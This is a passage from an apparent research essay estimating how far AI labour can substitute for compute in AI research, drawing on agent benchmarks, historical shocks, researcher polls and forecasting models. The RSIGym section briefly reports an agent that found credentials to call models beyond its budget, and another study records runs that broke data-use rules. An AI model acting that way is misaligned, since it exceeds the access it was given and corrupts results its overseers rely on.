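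A laboratory that gave good researchers a tenth of the usual compute would lose some of them to rivals, probably the best ones first. The low-compute groups would then look worse partly because of who had left. Who volunteers can distort a trial before it begins. In February 2026, METR announced that it was redesigning its second study of developer productivity because the spread of AI had produced selection effects. Researchers in different groups may also swap ideas, which shrinks the measured differences. A company that ran such an experiment would learn something useful about its own budget but would have little reason to publish the results.

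### Short-run and long-run substitution

A trial can also give the wrong σ if it ends before teams have learned to work with their new inputs. Suppose a laboratory has 10 researchers and 1,000 chips. Its usual method, broad automated search, needs 1 researcher and 100 chips per unit of research, so it produces 10 units. A funder then gives it 90 more researchers. With the old method it still produces 10 units, since it has no spare chips. An alternative method, in which people carefully design small experiments, needs 5 researchers and 20 chips per unit. Once the laboratory has mastered this method and found the best split between the two, output rises to 25 units. From a two-month trial, one would conclude that researchers and chips are perfect complements, but after two years one would see that ten times the labour had multiplied output by 2.5.

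Charles Jones developed this idea into a general theory in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005). Each known technique allows little substitution, so σ is below 1 in the short run. Over time firms discover more techniques and pick whichever suits their current inputs, so the long-run production function is the outer edge of all the techniques. Jones showed that if the productivities of new techniques follow a Pareto distribution, in which very good draws are rare but not vanishingly so, the long-run function approaches Cobb-Douglas. Nobody knows whether AI research methods follow such a distribution, but the theory shows that a short trial could find a low σ even if there is no ceiling in the long run.

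Experiments with AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) suggest that results depend heavily on how the agents are organised. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested agents on past machine-learning competitions. After 72 hours, a single agent with one GPU outperformed 63.5 percent of human entrants. Eight agents with eight GPUs reached only 65.2 percent when each started from scratch every time, but 76.0 percent when they built on a shared pool of solutions. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) finds that 20 agents working separately achieve 60 to 94 percent of the gain from about 100, whereas agents grouped into teams keep improving for longer. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced GPU programs with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than those produced by independent agents.

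Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that such ways of working in parallel are a technology. In the past, they improved fast enough that laboratories usually lacked inputs rather than ways to use them. Under automation, inputs could grow faster than these methods improve.

Short trials can also understate complementarity. A team that suddenly gets more people may first work through a backlog, such as old results that nobody had time to analyse, and its early gains would then overstate what labour can do on fixed compute. Measuring output every few months would show which effect is stronger. If D starts high and falls, the teams are adapting, but if it rises, they are probably running out of easy work.

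For a software intelligence explosion lasting a year, forecasters need a σ between the short-run and long-run values. If fast AI researchers could reorganise within weeks, the long-run σ of human teams would be the better guide. But a laboratory learns which methods suit abundant labour partly by running experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow the reorganisation as well as the research.

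### Proposals, and agents as cheap labour

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also proposed scaling experiments to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. They acknowledged that very few organisations have enough compute to test methods at frontier scale.

Cunningham and colleagues go further and ask laboratories to randomise both labour and experimental compute. They describe this as expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost or, cheaper still, surveying research managers.

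AI agents have several advantages over people as subjects. Copies of one model start with equal skill, don't resign, and don't share information with other groups unless they are allowed to. An experimenter can also set the amount of labour precisely by limiting the number of agents or the tokens they write. Forecasts of automated research concern AI labour, so results from agents may be more relevant to them than results from people.

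Trials with AI models are also far cheaper than trials with human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well both design experiments. Its best model cost $282 per attempt, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. If a run that is low on both inputs cost $282, even the trial that doubles the inputs, which needs about 13,700 runs, would cost less than $6 million. The trial that multiplies them by ten would cost under $200,000. The *TasteVal* evaluation of 20 models involved more than 900 runs.

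These calculations assume that labour and compute carry equal weight, which may be far from true for agents. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign by AI agents that cost about $11,800, of which the agents' own thinking accounted for 9 percent and GPU time for the rest. A tenfold trial with 30 such campaigns per group would cost about $8 million. But if labour's weight is also 9 percent, D at ρ = −0.4 falls from 0.51 to 0.18, because extra labour makes little difference at that starting point. The trial would then need about 240 campaigns per group and $63 million. An experimenter could avoid much of this added cost by starting with more agents per GPU. The balance is quite different in TasteVal, where GPU time accounts for $100 of the $282 (40 GPU-hours at $2.50 each).

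Jaffe and Sherburn found that results varied so much between their eight tasks that the choice of tasks dominated the uncertainty, which running more copies would not fix. Running each task in all four groups would cancel out differences in difficulty. But if σ itself differs between tasks, a reliable average requires a larger collection of research problems.

### What agent studies have varied so far

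TasteVal comes closest to testing the effect of more labour on fixed compute. One model, the Researcher, chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same for every Researcher, writes the code. The Researcher has 40 hours on a single H100 chip, and its thinking is limited only by a five-day deadline. Jaffe and Sherburn express performance as a compute multiplier. A Researcher that needs 20 hours to match a score the best human expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

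They ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, plus a fourth setting that forced it to keep thinking while experiments ran. The multiplier rose across the four settings. The fourth setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the third, for 53 percent more total cost, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. More thinking probably saved some compute. To estimate σ, they would also need to vary the compute budget and see whether the saving shrank as compute became scarcer.

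Better models raised the compute multiplier more than extra thinking did. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 5.5 in 2026, it rose about 85-fold, from 0.03 to 2.30. This supports Davidson's argument that smarter researchers can get far more out of the same chips. But a large saving in compute can come with only a modest gain in results if scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. The final score relative to the human expert doubled only every 14.6 months, while the compute multiplier had been doubling every 3 months since December 2025. A forecast of progress on fixed compute depends more on the growth rate of the final score.

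In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for the paid services that agents use to train and test a smaller model. Four runs had $1,000 for these services, up from $500 in earlier runs. Three of the four scored higher, two of them only slightly, and the fourth scored lower. No run used up its allowance, and each combination of agent, task and budget was run only once. The cost of running the agents themselves was billed separately with no matching limit, so the experimenters didn't hold labour fixed. They stopped and excluded one run in which Opus 5 found credentials that let it call other models outside the budget. A randomised trial with AI labour would have to guard against this, because an agent that can get extra inputs is no longer limited to those it was randomly assigned.

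Labour can change when an experiment adds compute, even when nobody cheats. METR gave its agents four GPU machines to run experiments in parallel, where earlier versions had one. The agents spent less time waiting and used up their thinking budget about twice as fast, so the extra compute also increased labour, much as it does in companies. Other studies control only one input. *AutoScientists* (2026) gives competing systems the same compute for experiments, but its own agents write more tokens than the rival system's. For part of its evaluation, *PrimeScientist* (2026) gives systems the same limit of a million tokens per task but leaves compute free.

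METR's main results pool the two inputs. Each run could spend up to $10,000 on thinking and GPU time together, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost. The two best models made training about 1 to 1.5 percent faster. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent speedup, and the two whom METR interviewed had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." People and agents improved the same program with very different mixes of inputs. This comparison gives no value for σ, even though it looks like substitution, because an hour of an expert's work and an hour of an agent's are different kinds of labour.

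*AIRA_2* includes a comparison that resembles the four-group design. It tests full agents, which can inspect results and fix their own errors, against simpler ones that write each solution in a single step. Both use eight GPUs. The simpler agents trail by 5.5 percentile points after 3 hours and 2.3 after 72. The gap narrows partly because the score has a ceiling, but it still narrows when each percentile P is converted to P/(100 − P), as in the study's scaling model. On that scale, the simpler agents achieve 80 percent of the full agents' result after 3 hours and 88 percent after 72.

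A longer run gives agents more time to think as well as more GPU time, so the narrower gap between good and poor agents doesn't show that compute made up for poor labour. If both inputs rise by the same factor, the CES function with constant returns keeps the ratio of good agents' output to poor agents' output the same at every value of σ, so the narrowing must come from something else, or from noise. The standard errors on the individual scores are over three points. The study's comparison of one, two, four and eight agents has the same limitation, because each agent has its own GPU.

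None of these studies randomises labour and compute separately. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment as missing evidence. Most existing studies were designed to compare models or research systems, and fixing the budget is a sensible way to make that comparison fair. For example, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight H200 chips for every run.

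Such experiments usually have too few samples to detect an interaction. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one prediction task. Scores varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. They calculated that detecting the differences between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take twice as many runs per group, and four groups instead of two. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so an experimenter who didn't check for cheating could easily mistake its effect for the benefit of an extra input.

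The agents may also not do the kind of research that matters. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 a single GPU and up to 24 hours to beat the existing methods in recent papers. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs and stopped making progress after about 9 hours. When most runs achieve nothing, their log output is undefined. Later models are much better, but Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of their models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component. An estimate of σ from such work would mostly describe the tuning and recombination of known methods. The inputs could be good substitutes in that work and still be strong complements in the search for a successor to the transformer.

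### Dismissed scientists, bombed universities and burnt laboratories

Historical events have sometimes varied research inputs separately, which no funder would do. Fabian Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, studied physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some departments lost many of their staff and others lost none. During the war, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings but not others. Waldinger compared changes in scientific output between departments that had lost different amounts of staff or buildings.

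When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by about 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower for decades. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared in the long run. Dismissing star scientists was especially damaging because they would have attracted other good researchers.

These figures are better evidence about the weights than about σ. In a CES function, the effects of small losses are proportional to the weights of the inputs, so a ratio of four to one suggests a weight of about 0.2 on facilities. AI laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute, so they seem to depend on equipment much more than those departments did. Losses of 10 percent are too small to reveal complementarity. With equal weights, losing a tenth of one input lowers output by 5.1 percent in the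 Cobb-Douglas case and 5.2 percent at ρ = −0.4. The useful evidence about σ comes from the largest losses and from departments that lost both people and buildings, which correspond to the low-low group of the four-group trial.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler, 2021) compared scientists affected by fires, explosions, floods and similar disasters at research institutions with comparable scientists who had no such accident. The output of scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials, built up over years for a particular purpose, fell substantially and stayed lower, while those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. Scientists in older laboratories also recovered, and were more likely to change research direction afterwards.

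Computing power is closer to the generic kind. A laboratory whose data centre burns down can rent other chips, if any are available, and run the same code. An AI researcher's specialised materials are datasets, training software and records of past experiments, which came from earlier labour as much as from earlier compute. The lasting damage that Baruffaldi and Gaessler found is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of compute would cripple AI research. The quick recoveries aren't evidence of easy substitution either, because the scientists may have replaced what they had lost.

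In theory, if returns to scale are constant, researchers could calculate the effect of adding staff exactly from the effect of losing compute. Of two initially identical laboratories, one keeps its staff but loses 90 percent of its compute, and the other keeps its compute but increases its staff tenfold. The second then has ten times as much of both inputs as the first, so it should produce ten times as much. If the first laboratory's output falls to 24 percent of its old level, the second's should rise to 2.4 times its old level.

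Losing compute only roughly imitates gaining researchers. After a loss, researchers still have their earlier knowledge and half-finished projects, and they can drop their least promising experiments first. This limits the fall in output and makes labour look like a good substitute for compute. A laboratory with ten times the staff, by contrast, has to find useful work for all of them, and some will duplicate what others do. Disruption biases the estimate the other way, since people who are clearing rubble or looking for new premises do less research whatever the value of σ. To match a thousandfold rise in labour, a laboratory would have to lose 99.9 percent of its compute, receive no replacements and keep the same staff long enough for their output to be measured.

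## From one researcher or company to the whole industry

Forecasters have no large trial or suitable accident to study, so they have asked AI researchers to imagine one. The answers are easy to collect and address the question directly, but most respondents were thinking of their own work. A researcher who lost nine-tenths of their compute could borrow chips from colleagues, and a company could rent some. If every company lost nine-tenths at once, nobody would have chips to spare.

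### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the 900-fold increase in labour from Forethought's forecast, with compute for experiments and training still growing at its recent rate and the extra AI labour running on separate chips. The interviewees estimated how much faster a past project of theirs would have gone, then how quickly frontier laboratories would make progress that would otherwise take several years or decades.

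| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× for 3 years' progress, 2–2.5× for 10, 3× for 30 |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× for 5 years' progress |
| 3 | 8–11×, perhaps far more | 20× for 60 years' progress |
| 4 | 10× | 10× for 3 years' progress, 2.5–3.3× for 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3× for 3 years' progress, 5–10× for 10 |

Forethought summarises the overall answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. With 900 times the labour, fixed compute and equal weights, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a speed-up of 20 to about −0.07. The five people's answers therefore cover almost the whole disputed range of ρ. The fourth person also expected the speed-up to shrink over time, while the fifth expected it to grow.

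The figures also combine progress from better software with progress from larger training runs. Both would improve AI in this scenario, but faster researchers wouldn't make the training runs grow any sooner. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, therefore doubles Forethought's figures to get a speed-up for software alone. It also notes that the interviewees' estimates are inconsistent. Their direct answers average about 5, but the separate gains they expected from fewer bugs, better experiments and so on multiply to about 14. Forethought found its interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

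Two informal polls asked about compute instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that among 185 people on Twitter, the median respondent expected that having ten times the compute would make their research 1.2 to 2 times as fast, towards the upper end of that range. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18 times as fast. They thought that with a tenth of their compute, they would work at 0.6 times their current pace, with answers ranging from 0.2 to 1.

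Taken literally, the two Slack medians fit a CES function with σ at about 0.63 and a weight on compute of 0.12. The tenfold loss lowers the pace more than the tenfold gain raises it, as expected if the inputs are complements. Under Cobb-Douglas, a tenfold loss that cuts the pace to 0.6 times its original level implies that a tenfold gain raises it to 1.67 times. A gain of 1.67 is well within the Twitter range, so replacing one Slack answer with the Twitter one could remove any sign of complementarity.

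Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that frontier research needs more compute than the work of the people they polled, so they lowered 0.6 to 0.4. They then guessed that cutting compute to a thirtieth would slow research to 22 percent of its pace. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so they would progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). This estimate depends more on the forecasters' adjustments than on the six poll answers.

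They also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much the quality of staff affects progress. The median answer was that a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. If that is roughly right, a forecaster who counts only the number of AI researchers will miss much of the gain from better ones.

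Researchers outside the leading companies may not feel short of compute. In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. That fits the low weight on compute in the Slack answers, but it is weak evidence about a laboratory that tests new architectures at nearly full scale. More recently, participants in five of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named data as a constraint. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. If telling them apart takes experiments, this is partly a compute constraint.

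AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over coding and then research. Its developers polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly progress depends on experimental compute. They acknowledge wide uncertainty, and their 90 percent range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Like the balanced groups in a randomised trial, the answer about doubling both would show how much duplicated work reduces the gain.

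Doubling one input is too small a change to reveal the elasticity of substitution, σ, though, because no manager's intuition is precise enough to tell complements from the Cobb-Douglas case. A tenfold increase would be large enough, but few managers have experienced anything close to that with the other input fixed. Managers would also need to know whether the extra people and chips go to their own team, their company or the whole industry.

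### Who loses the compute

Suppose a company with 100 research teams cuts one team's compute by 90%. The team can still use the company's code, datasets and results, and it can ask for chips that another team isn't using. Its output may fall by half while the company's total output hardly changes, because the other 99 teams get the chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe each team as doing roughly one small training run a week, with other teams using the chips while its members write code or study results. They guess that giving the most valuable team all of the compute instead of a fifth would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. A team's answer about extra compute therefore depends on how quickly it can prepare experiments. If AI did the coding almost instantly, they think the same team could go about five times as fast.

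A company that loses nine-tenths of its compute can rent chips or raise money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single growing firm can buy more chips without raising their price much. The company's researchers can also keep learning from rivals. If the company fails to replace its chips, some of its best people will leave and continue their work elsewhere, so the industry loses less than the company does.

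If all companies lost nine-tenths of their compute, they couldn't replace it by paying more for chips. Chip factories take time to expand, so for a while higher bids would only raise the price of a fixed supply. The companies would have to run smaller experiments, train smaller models or do different research.

| Who has a tenth of the compute | What stays the same | Main ways to adjust |
|---|---|---|
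| One team | Other teams' compute, shared code, final training runs | Borrow idle chips, use colleagues' results |
| One company | Rivals' research, the price of chips | Rent or buy chips, learn from rivals |
| Every company | The number of researchers and, at first, their methods | Smaller experiments and models, research that needs less compute |

The same distinction applies to a sudden abundance of labour. If one company automates its research and its rivals don't, chips become worth more to it than to them, and it can outbid them. One of Forethought's interviewees expected a company with so much AI labour to use some of it to earn money for more compute. If all companies automate at once, each will try this, but the total number of chips will stay the same until factories increase production.

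An industry-wide cut in compute may slow a company's algorithmic progress less than a cut to that company alone, if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Suppose the industry's largest training run determines the size of such an experiment, and a company has enough compute for 100 of them a year. If the company alone loses nine-tenths of its compute, it can run only 10, because its rivals' training runs are as large as ever. If all companies cut both research and training compute by nine-tenths, the largest run shrinks too, and each company can still run 100. Algorithmic progress might then continue almost as before. The models would still be worse, because they would get a tenth of the training compute. Methods developed in the smaller experiments might also work less well at the old scale.

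Slower growth in compute also differs from a sudden cut. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. This requires algorithmic progress to slow too, because otherwise better algorithms would sustain some of the lost growth. The result therefore depends on assuming a close link between compute and algorithmic progress across the industry. Polls of individual researchers can't confirm that link.

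### When teams do the same work twice

Even an accurate survey of individual teams could give the wrong answer for the industry, because teams duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 equal teams each make 10 findings a year. If one team doubles both its staff and compute and makes 20, its manager can truthfully report that doubling the inputs doubled the output.

But other teams would have made some of the extra findings anyway. Suppose total progress is proportional to the combined inputs of all teams raised to the power λ = 0.5. If one of the 100 teams doubles its inputs, the combined inputs rise by 1 percent and total progress by only about 0.5 percent. If all 100 teams double their inputs, each still counts 20 findings instead of 10, but many more of these duplicate another team's. Total progress rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, although the managers' reports add up to a doubling.

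| λ | One team doubles: gain in total progress | All teams double | All teams grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.23× | 2.0× |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.41× | 3.2× |
| 0.7 | 0.7% | 1.62× | 5.0× |
| 1 | 1% | 2× | 10× |

Duplicated research effort can look like complementarity between labour and compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour on fixed compute raises research effort 32-fold, but duplication with λ = 0.5 limits the speedup in progress to 5.6-fold. Complementarity with ρ = −0.4 and no duplication gives a similar speedup of 4.9-fold. The two explanations differ at larger scales: a millionfold rise in labour would speed up progress 32-fold under duplication, but only about 5.6-fold under complementarity, where research has reached its ceiling.

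λ may also fall as the number of researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the tasks that are easiest to split up first, so each further batch of researchers would find less work to do side by side. The suggestion came from the economist Phil Trammell.

Trammell (2026) has since developed the idea in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least build the same factory again and get twice the goods, whereas a laboratory that repeats its research only produces the same paper again. Trammell also argues that today's tools limit how many researchers can be useful at once. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install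 and test improvements in sequence.

In Trammell's model, the effective research input is the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount that current methods of dividing and combining work can absorb. If these methods improve at least as fast as the inputs grow, the usual conditions for an explosion still apply. If they improve more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

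Some experiments have steps that must run one after another, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Faster chips or a method with fewer steps would shorten them. This limit is easy to mistake for a shortage of compute. If an industry with a thousand times the labour progressed only five times as fast, the difference would matter a great deal, because buying more chips would relieve only a shortage of compute.

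It isn't clear whether AI researchers would duplicate more work than people do. Copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kokotajlo and Lifland offer what they call a wild guess that a lack of diversity would slow research to between 0.28 and 0.95 times the pace it would otherwise have. One of Forethought's interviewees described a related problem in large organisations, where additional engineers can slow a project down by giving each other more code to review.

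Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay this. But the result would apply only to a single coordinated group. Companies that keep their failed experiments secret probably duplicate more work.

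### Shifting to research that needs less compute

When teams duplicate each other's work, extra inputs increase the industry's progress less than they increase a single team's. But the industry can sometimes substitute researchers for compute more easily than a single team can, because it can move resources between kinds of research. If compute gets scarce, a team working on new architectures may have no good way to use more people, but the industry can move people and money to better training data or to scaffolding.

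The economists Oberfield and Raval (2014) studied the same problem in factories in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, each plant uses somewhat more machines per worker. Plants that already rely heavily on machines also gain customers, because their costs rise less. Both effects raise the amount of capital per worker in the industry. In the simplest version of their model, the elasticity for the industry is

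σ(industry) = (1 − χ) × σ(plant) + χ × ε,

where ε measures how readily customers switch between the plants' products. The weight χ depends on how much the plants differ:

χ = Σ θᵢ(αᵢ − α)² / [α(1 − α)]

Here αᵢ is capital's share of costs at plant i, α is its share in the whole industry and θᵢ is the plant's share of the industry's total costs. If all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, χ is zero and customers can't change the industry's mix by switching between plants. Oberfield and Raval estimate σ at about 0.7 for US manufacturing, the value that sceptics borrow for AI research. That figure includes switching between plants, so it doesn't measure substitution within a single plant.

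To apply the formula to AI, suppose half of research spending goes to architecture research, where compute is 80 percent of costs, and half to scaffolding research, where it is 20 percent. Then χ is 0.36. If σ is 0.5 within each kind of research and ε is 2, σ for the industry is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 2, or 1.04, so compute and labour are slight substitutes across the industry even though they are strong complements in every team.

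This flexibility disappears when labour becomes very abundant. The table follows the same hypothetical industry as AI makes labour cheaper.

| Cost of labour relative to compute | Labour per unit of compute | Share of spending on architectures | σ for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 1 | 50% | 1.04 |
| A tenth | 8 | 22% | 0.74 |
| A thousandth | 117 | 7% | 0.51 |

By the last row, the industry has moved almost all its spending to scaffolding. But labour is now so cheap that compute makes up most of the cost of scaffolding too, so further switching would help little. With over a hundred times as much labour per unit of compute, σ is almost back to its value within teams. Switching would keep helping only if some valuable research needed almost no compute.

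The result also depends on ε, which here measures how well progress in one kind of research makes up for a lack of it in the other. Nobody has estimated ε. If better scaffolding can't replace the better architectures AI needs, ε might be 0.2. The industry's σ would then start at 0.39, lower than within teams. Research results also aren't sold in a market like the one Oberfield and Raval describe, so the formula is better for showing how the effects combine than for producing an estimate.

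Forecasters expect some reallocation towards research that needs less compute. AI Futures Project leaves this shift out of its model and lists it as one reason progress might be faster than the model predicts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that smaller experiments and work such as complicated scaffolding would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast once AI could do all the coding. One of Forethought's interviewees expected companies to train many more specialised models, because fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a task) is limited more by talent than by compute.

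### Slow corporations

Nobody has seen a company with thousands of times today's labour per chip, so another approach is to imagine one with far less. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops the slow-company comparison that Greenblatt uses to argue against low ceilings. It describes three companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
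|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like today's median | Like today's companies after fast hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thought in one calendar year. SlowCorp's staff have only a week to use a year's worth of compute. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain, at least tenfold and perhaps twentyfold. Otherwise, the returns to labour would have to run out just above today's level, the coincidence Greenblatt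 finds suspicious.

The comparison allows for duplicated work. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many, but the effects are about the same size if λ is 0.7 for the smaller change and 0.3 for the larger change. Leaving quality aside, SlowCorp then has about 155 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 160 times more. With equal Cobb-Douglas weights, SlowCorp would achieve about a twelfth as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 13 times as much. If ρ is −0.4 and NormalCorp's inputs are in balance, SlowCorp would achieve a thirty-seventh as much and AutomatedCorp four times as much. A sceptic can therefore reject the symmetry, but must then accept that SlowCorp would get almost nothing done.

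The essay considers this reply with the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with only a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. It responds by citing the enormous growth of compute since AlexNet. Again, this growth is evidence against the sceptic only if raw compute is the right unit.

A commenter makes the more damaging objection that nobody today has methods for using SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. Companies developed their current methods for roughly the current mix of labour and compute. They adapted to more compute over many years, whereas SlowCorp would get its mix overnight. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated far more of their tests and designed training runs to finish in a day. A SlowCorp with those methods would still progress more slowly than today's companies, but much faster than one that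 started with today's methods.

The objection means that SlowCorp is held back by both a lack of labour and unsuitable methods. AutomatedCorp has abundant labour, but its methods would also be unsuitable at first, which would reduce its early gains, though the commenter thinks that with so much labour it could soon fix them. The guess of tenfold therefore probably overstates the effect of labour alone, and nobody can say by how much, because it is very hard to imagine an industry that had developed with 625,000 chips per researcher.

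The essay also applies its thought experiment to a whole civilisation. It imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, whose researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much compute as we do. They could ask whether thinking at our speed would help them. Since they would have built their methods around their own mix of compute and researchers, this version avoids the problem of methods that don't suit the mix. But the answer is much harder to guess, because nobody has experience of research under those conditions.

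The participants also consider having AutomatedCorp aim for a smaller training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of what it could otherwise carry out, and run many experiments close to that scale. By one participant's estimate, this would set the company back a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate. If abundant labour then made progress at the smaller scale many times faster, the company would soon catch up. This would weaken the bottleneck argument considerably, unless the important methods don't work on smaller models. Another participant doubts that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2.

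### A tenfold cut and a sixfold slowdown

In a 2026 calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company that loses 90 percent of its compute and gains none afterwards takes about six times as long to get from one level of AI capability to the next, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The calculation assumes that the cut falls equally on compute for experiments, running AI researchers and final training runs.

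The estimate combines a direct loss of training compute with a loss of research effort. Let T be the compute spent on training each year, A the efficiency of the software and E the company's effective training compute, which measures the capability of its best model. E grows each year by T × A, so its growth rate is TA/E. Right after the cut, that rate falls to a tenth of its previous value. Because the company keeps its existing model and its software keeps improving, the rate then recovers somewhat, until E and A grow at the same rate g and E = TA/g.

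Now compare the company with an identical one that kept its chips, at the same level of E. If N is the factor by which progress is slower, the company with a tenth of the training compute must have software that is 10/N times as efficient. Better software is also harder to improve. The model assumes that the growth rate of A is research effort divided by A^β, where a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor F, then

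N = F × (10/N)^β, and therefore N = (F × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

The returns to research effort are 1/β. Progress slows by only the factor F when β is close to zero, and by the full factor of 10 when β is very large. The table applies the formula to the 40 percent that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose and, as an illustration, to the Slack answers about having a tenth of the compute.

| Research effort after the cut | Slowdown if returns are 2 | Slowdown if returns are 1 | Slowdown if returns are 0.5 |
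|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (highest Slack answer) | 2.2× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 60% (Slack median) | 3.0× | 4.1× | 5.5× |
| 40% (adjusted) | 4.0× | 5.0× | 6.3× |
| 20% (lowest Slack answer) | 6.3× | 7.1× | 7.9× |

In the first row, the cut doesn't affect research effort, but progress still slows because the company has less compute for final training. A large slowdown by itself is therefore not evidence that researchers can't replace experiments.

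The rest of the slowdown depends on F, which is estimated only from opinion. The main uncertainty in the published range is the current rate of software progress, which affects the estimate of β. The next most important value is the effect of experimental compute on research, which the model's developers took from their poll of AI researchers. The simulation builds on the poll result in careful detail but doesn't test it. A median of about six can't be used to show that compute and labour are complements, because it already depends on the respondents' beliefs about the importance of compute.

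Other assumptions could raise or lower the figure. The calculation treats AI development as one continuous training run, so it leaves out the extra slowdown from having to train a new model from scratch on a smaller budget. If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a company's coding, the median falls to about five. Once AI does the research, a cut in compute also reduces the number of researchers.

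The model describes a single leading company, so predicting the effect of a worldwide limit on compute requires adjusting the figure. If only one company loses its chips, it can still use what its rivals discover, but under a worldwide limit the rivals would discover less too. On the other hand, all the companies would be competing with smaller models and would have a strong reason to develop methods suited to their remaining compute.

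## How knowledge from other laboratories distorts comparisons

In economics, a spillover is a benefit that one company gains from research another company paid for. Spillovers make it risky to estimate σ by comparing a laboratory with little compute to one with a lot, because some of the first laboratory's progress comes from experiments run on the second one's chips.

### How the knowledge travels

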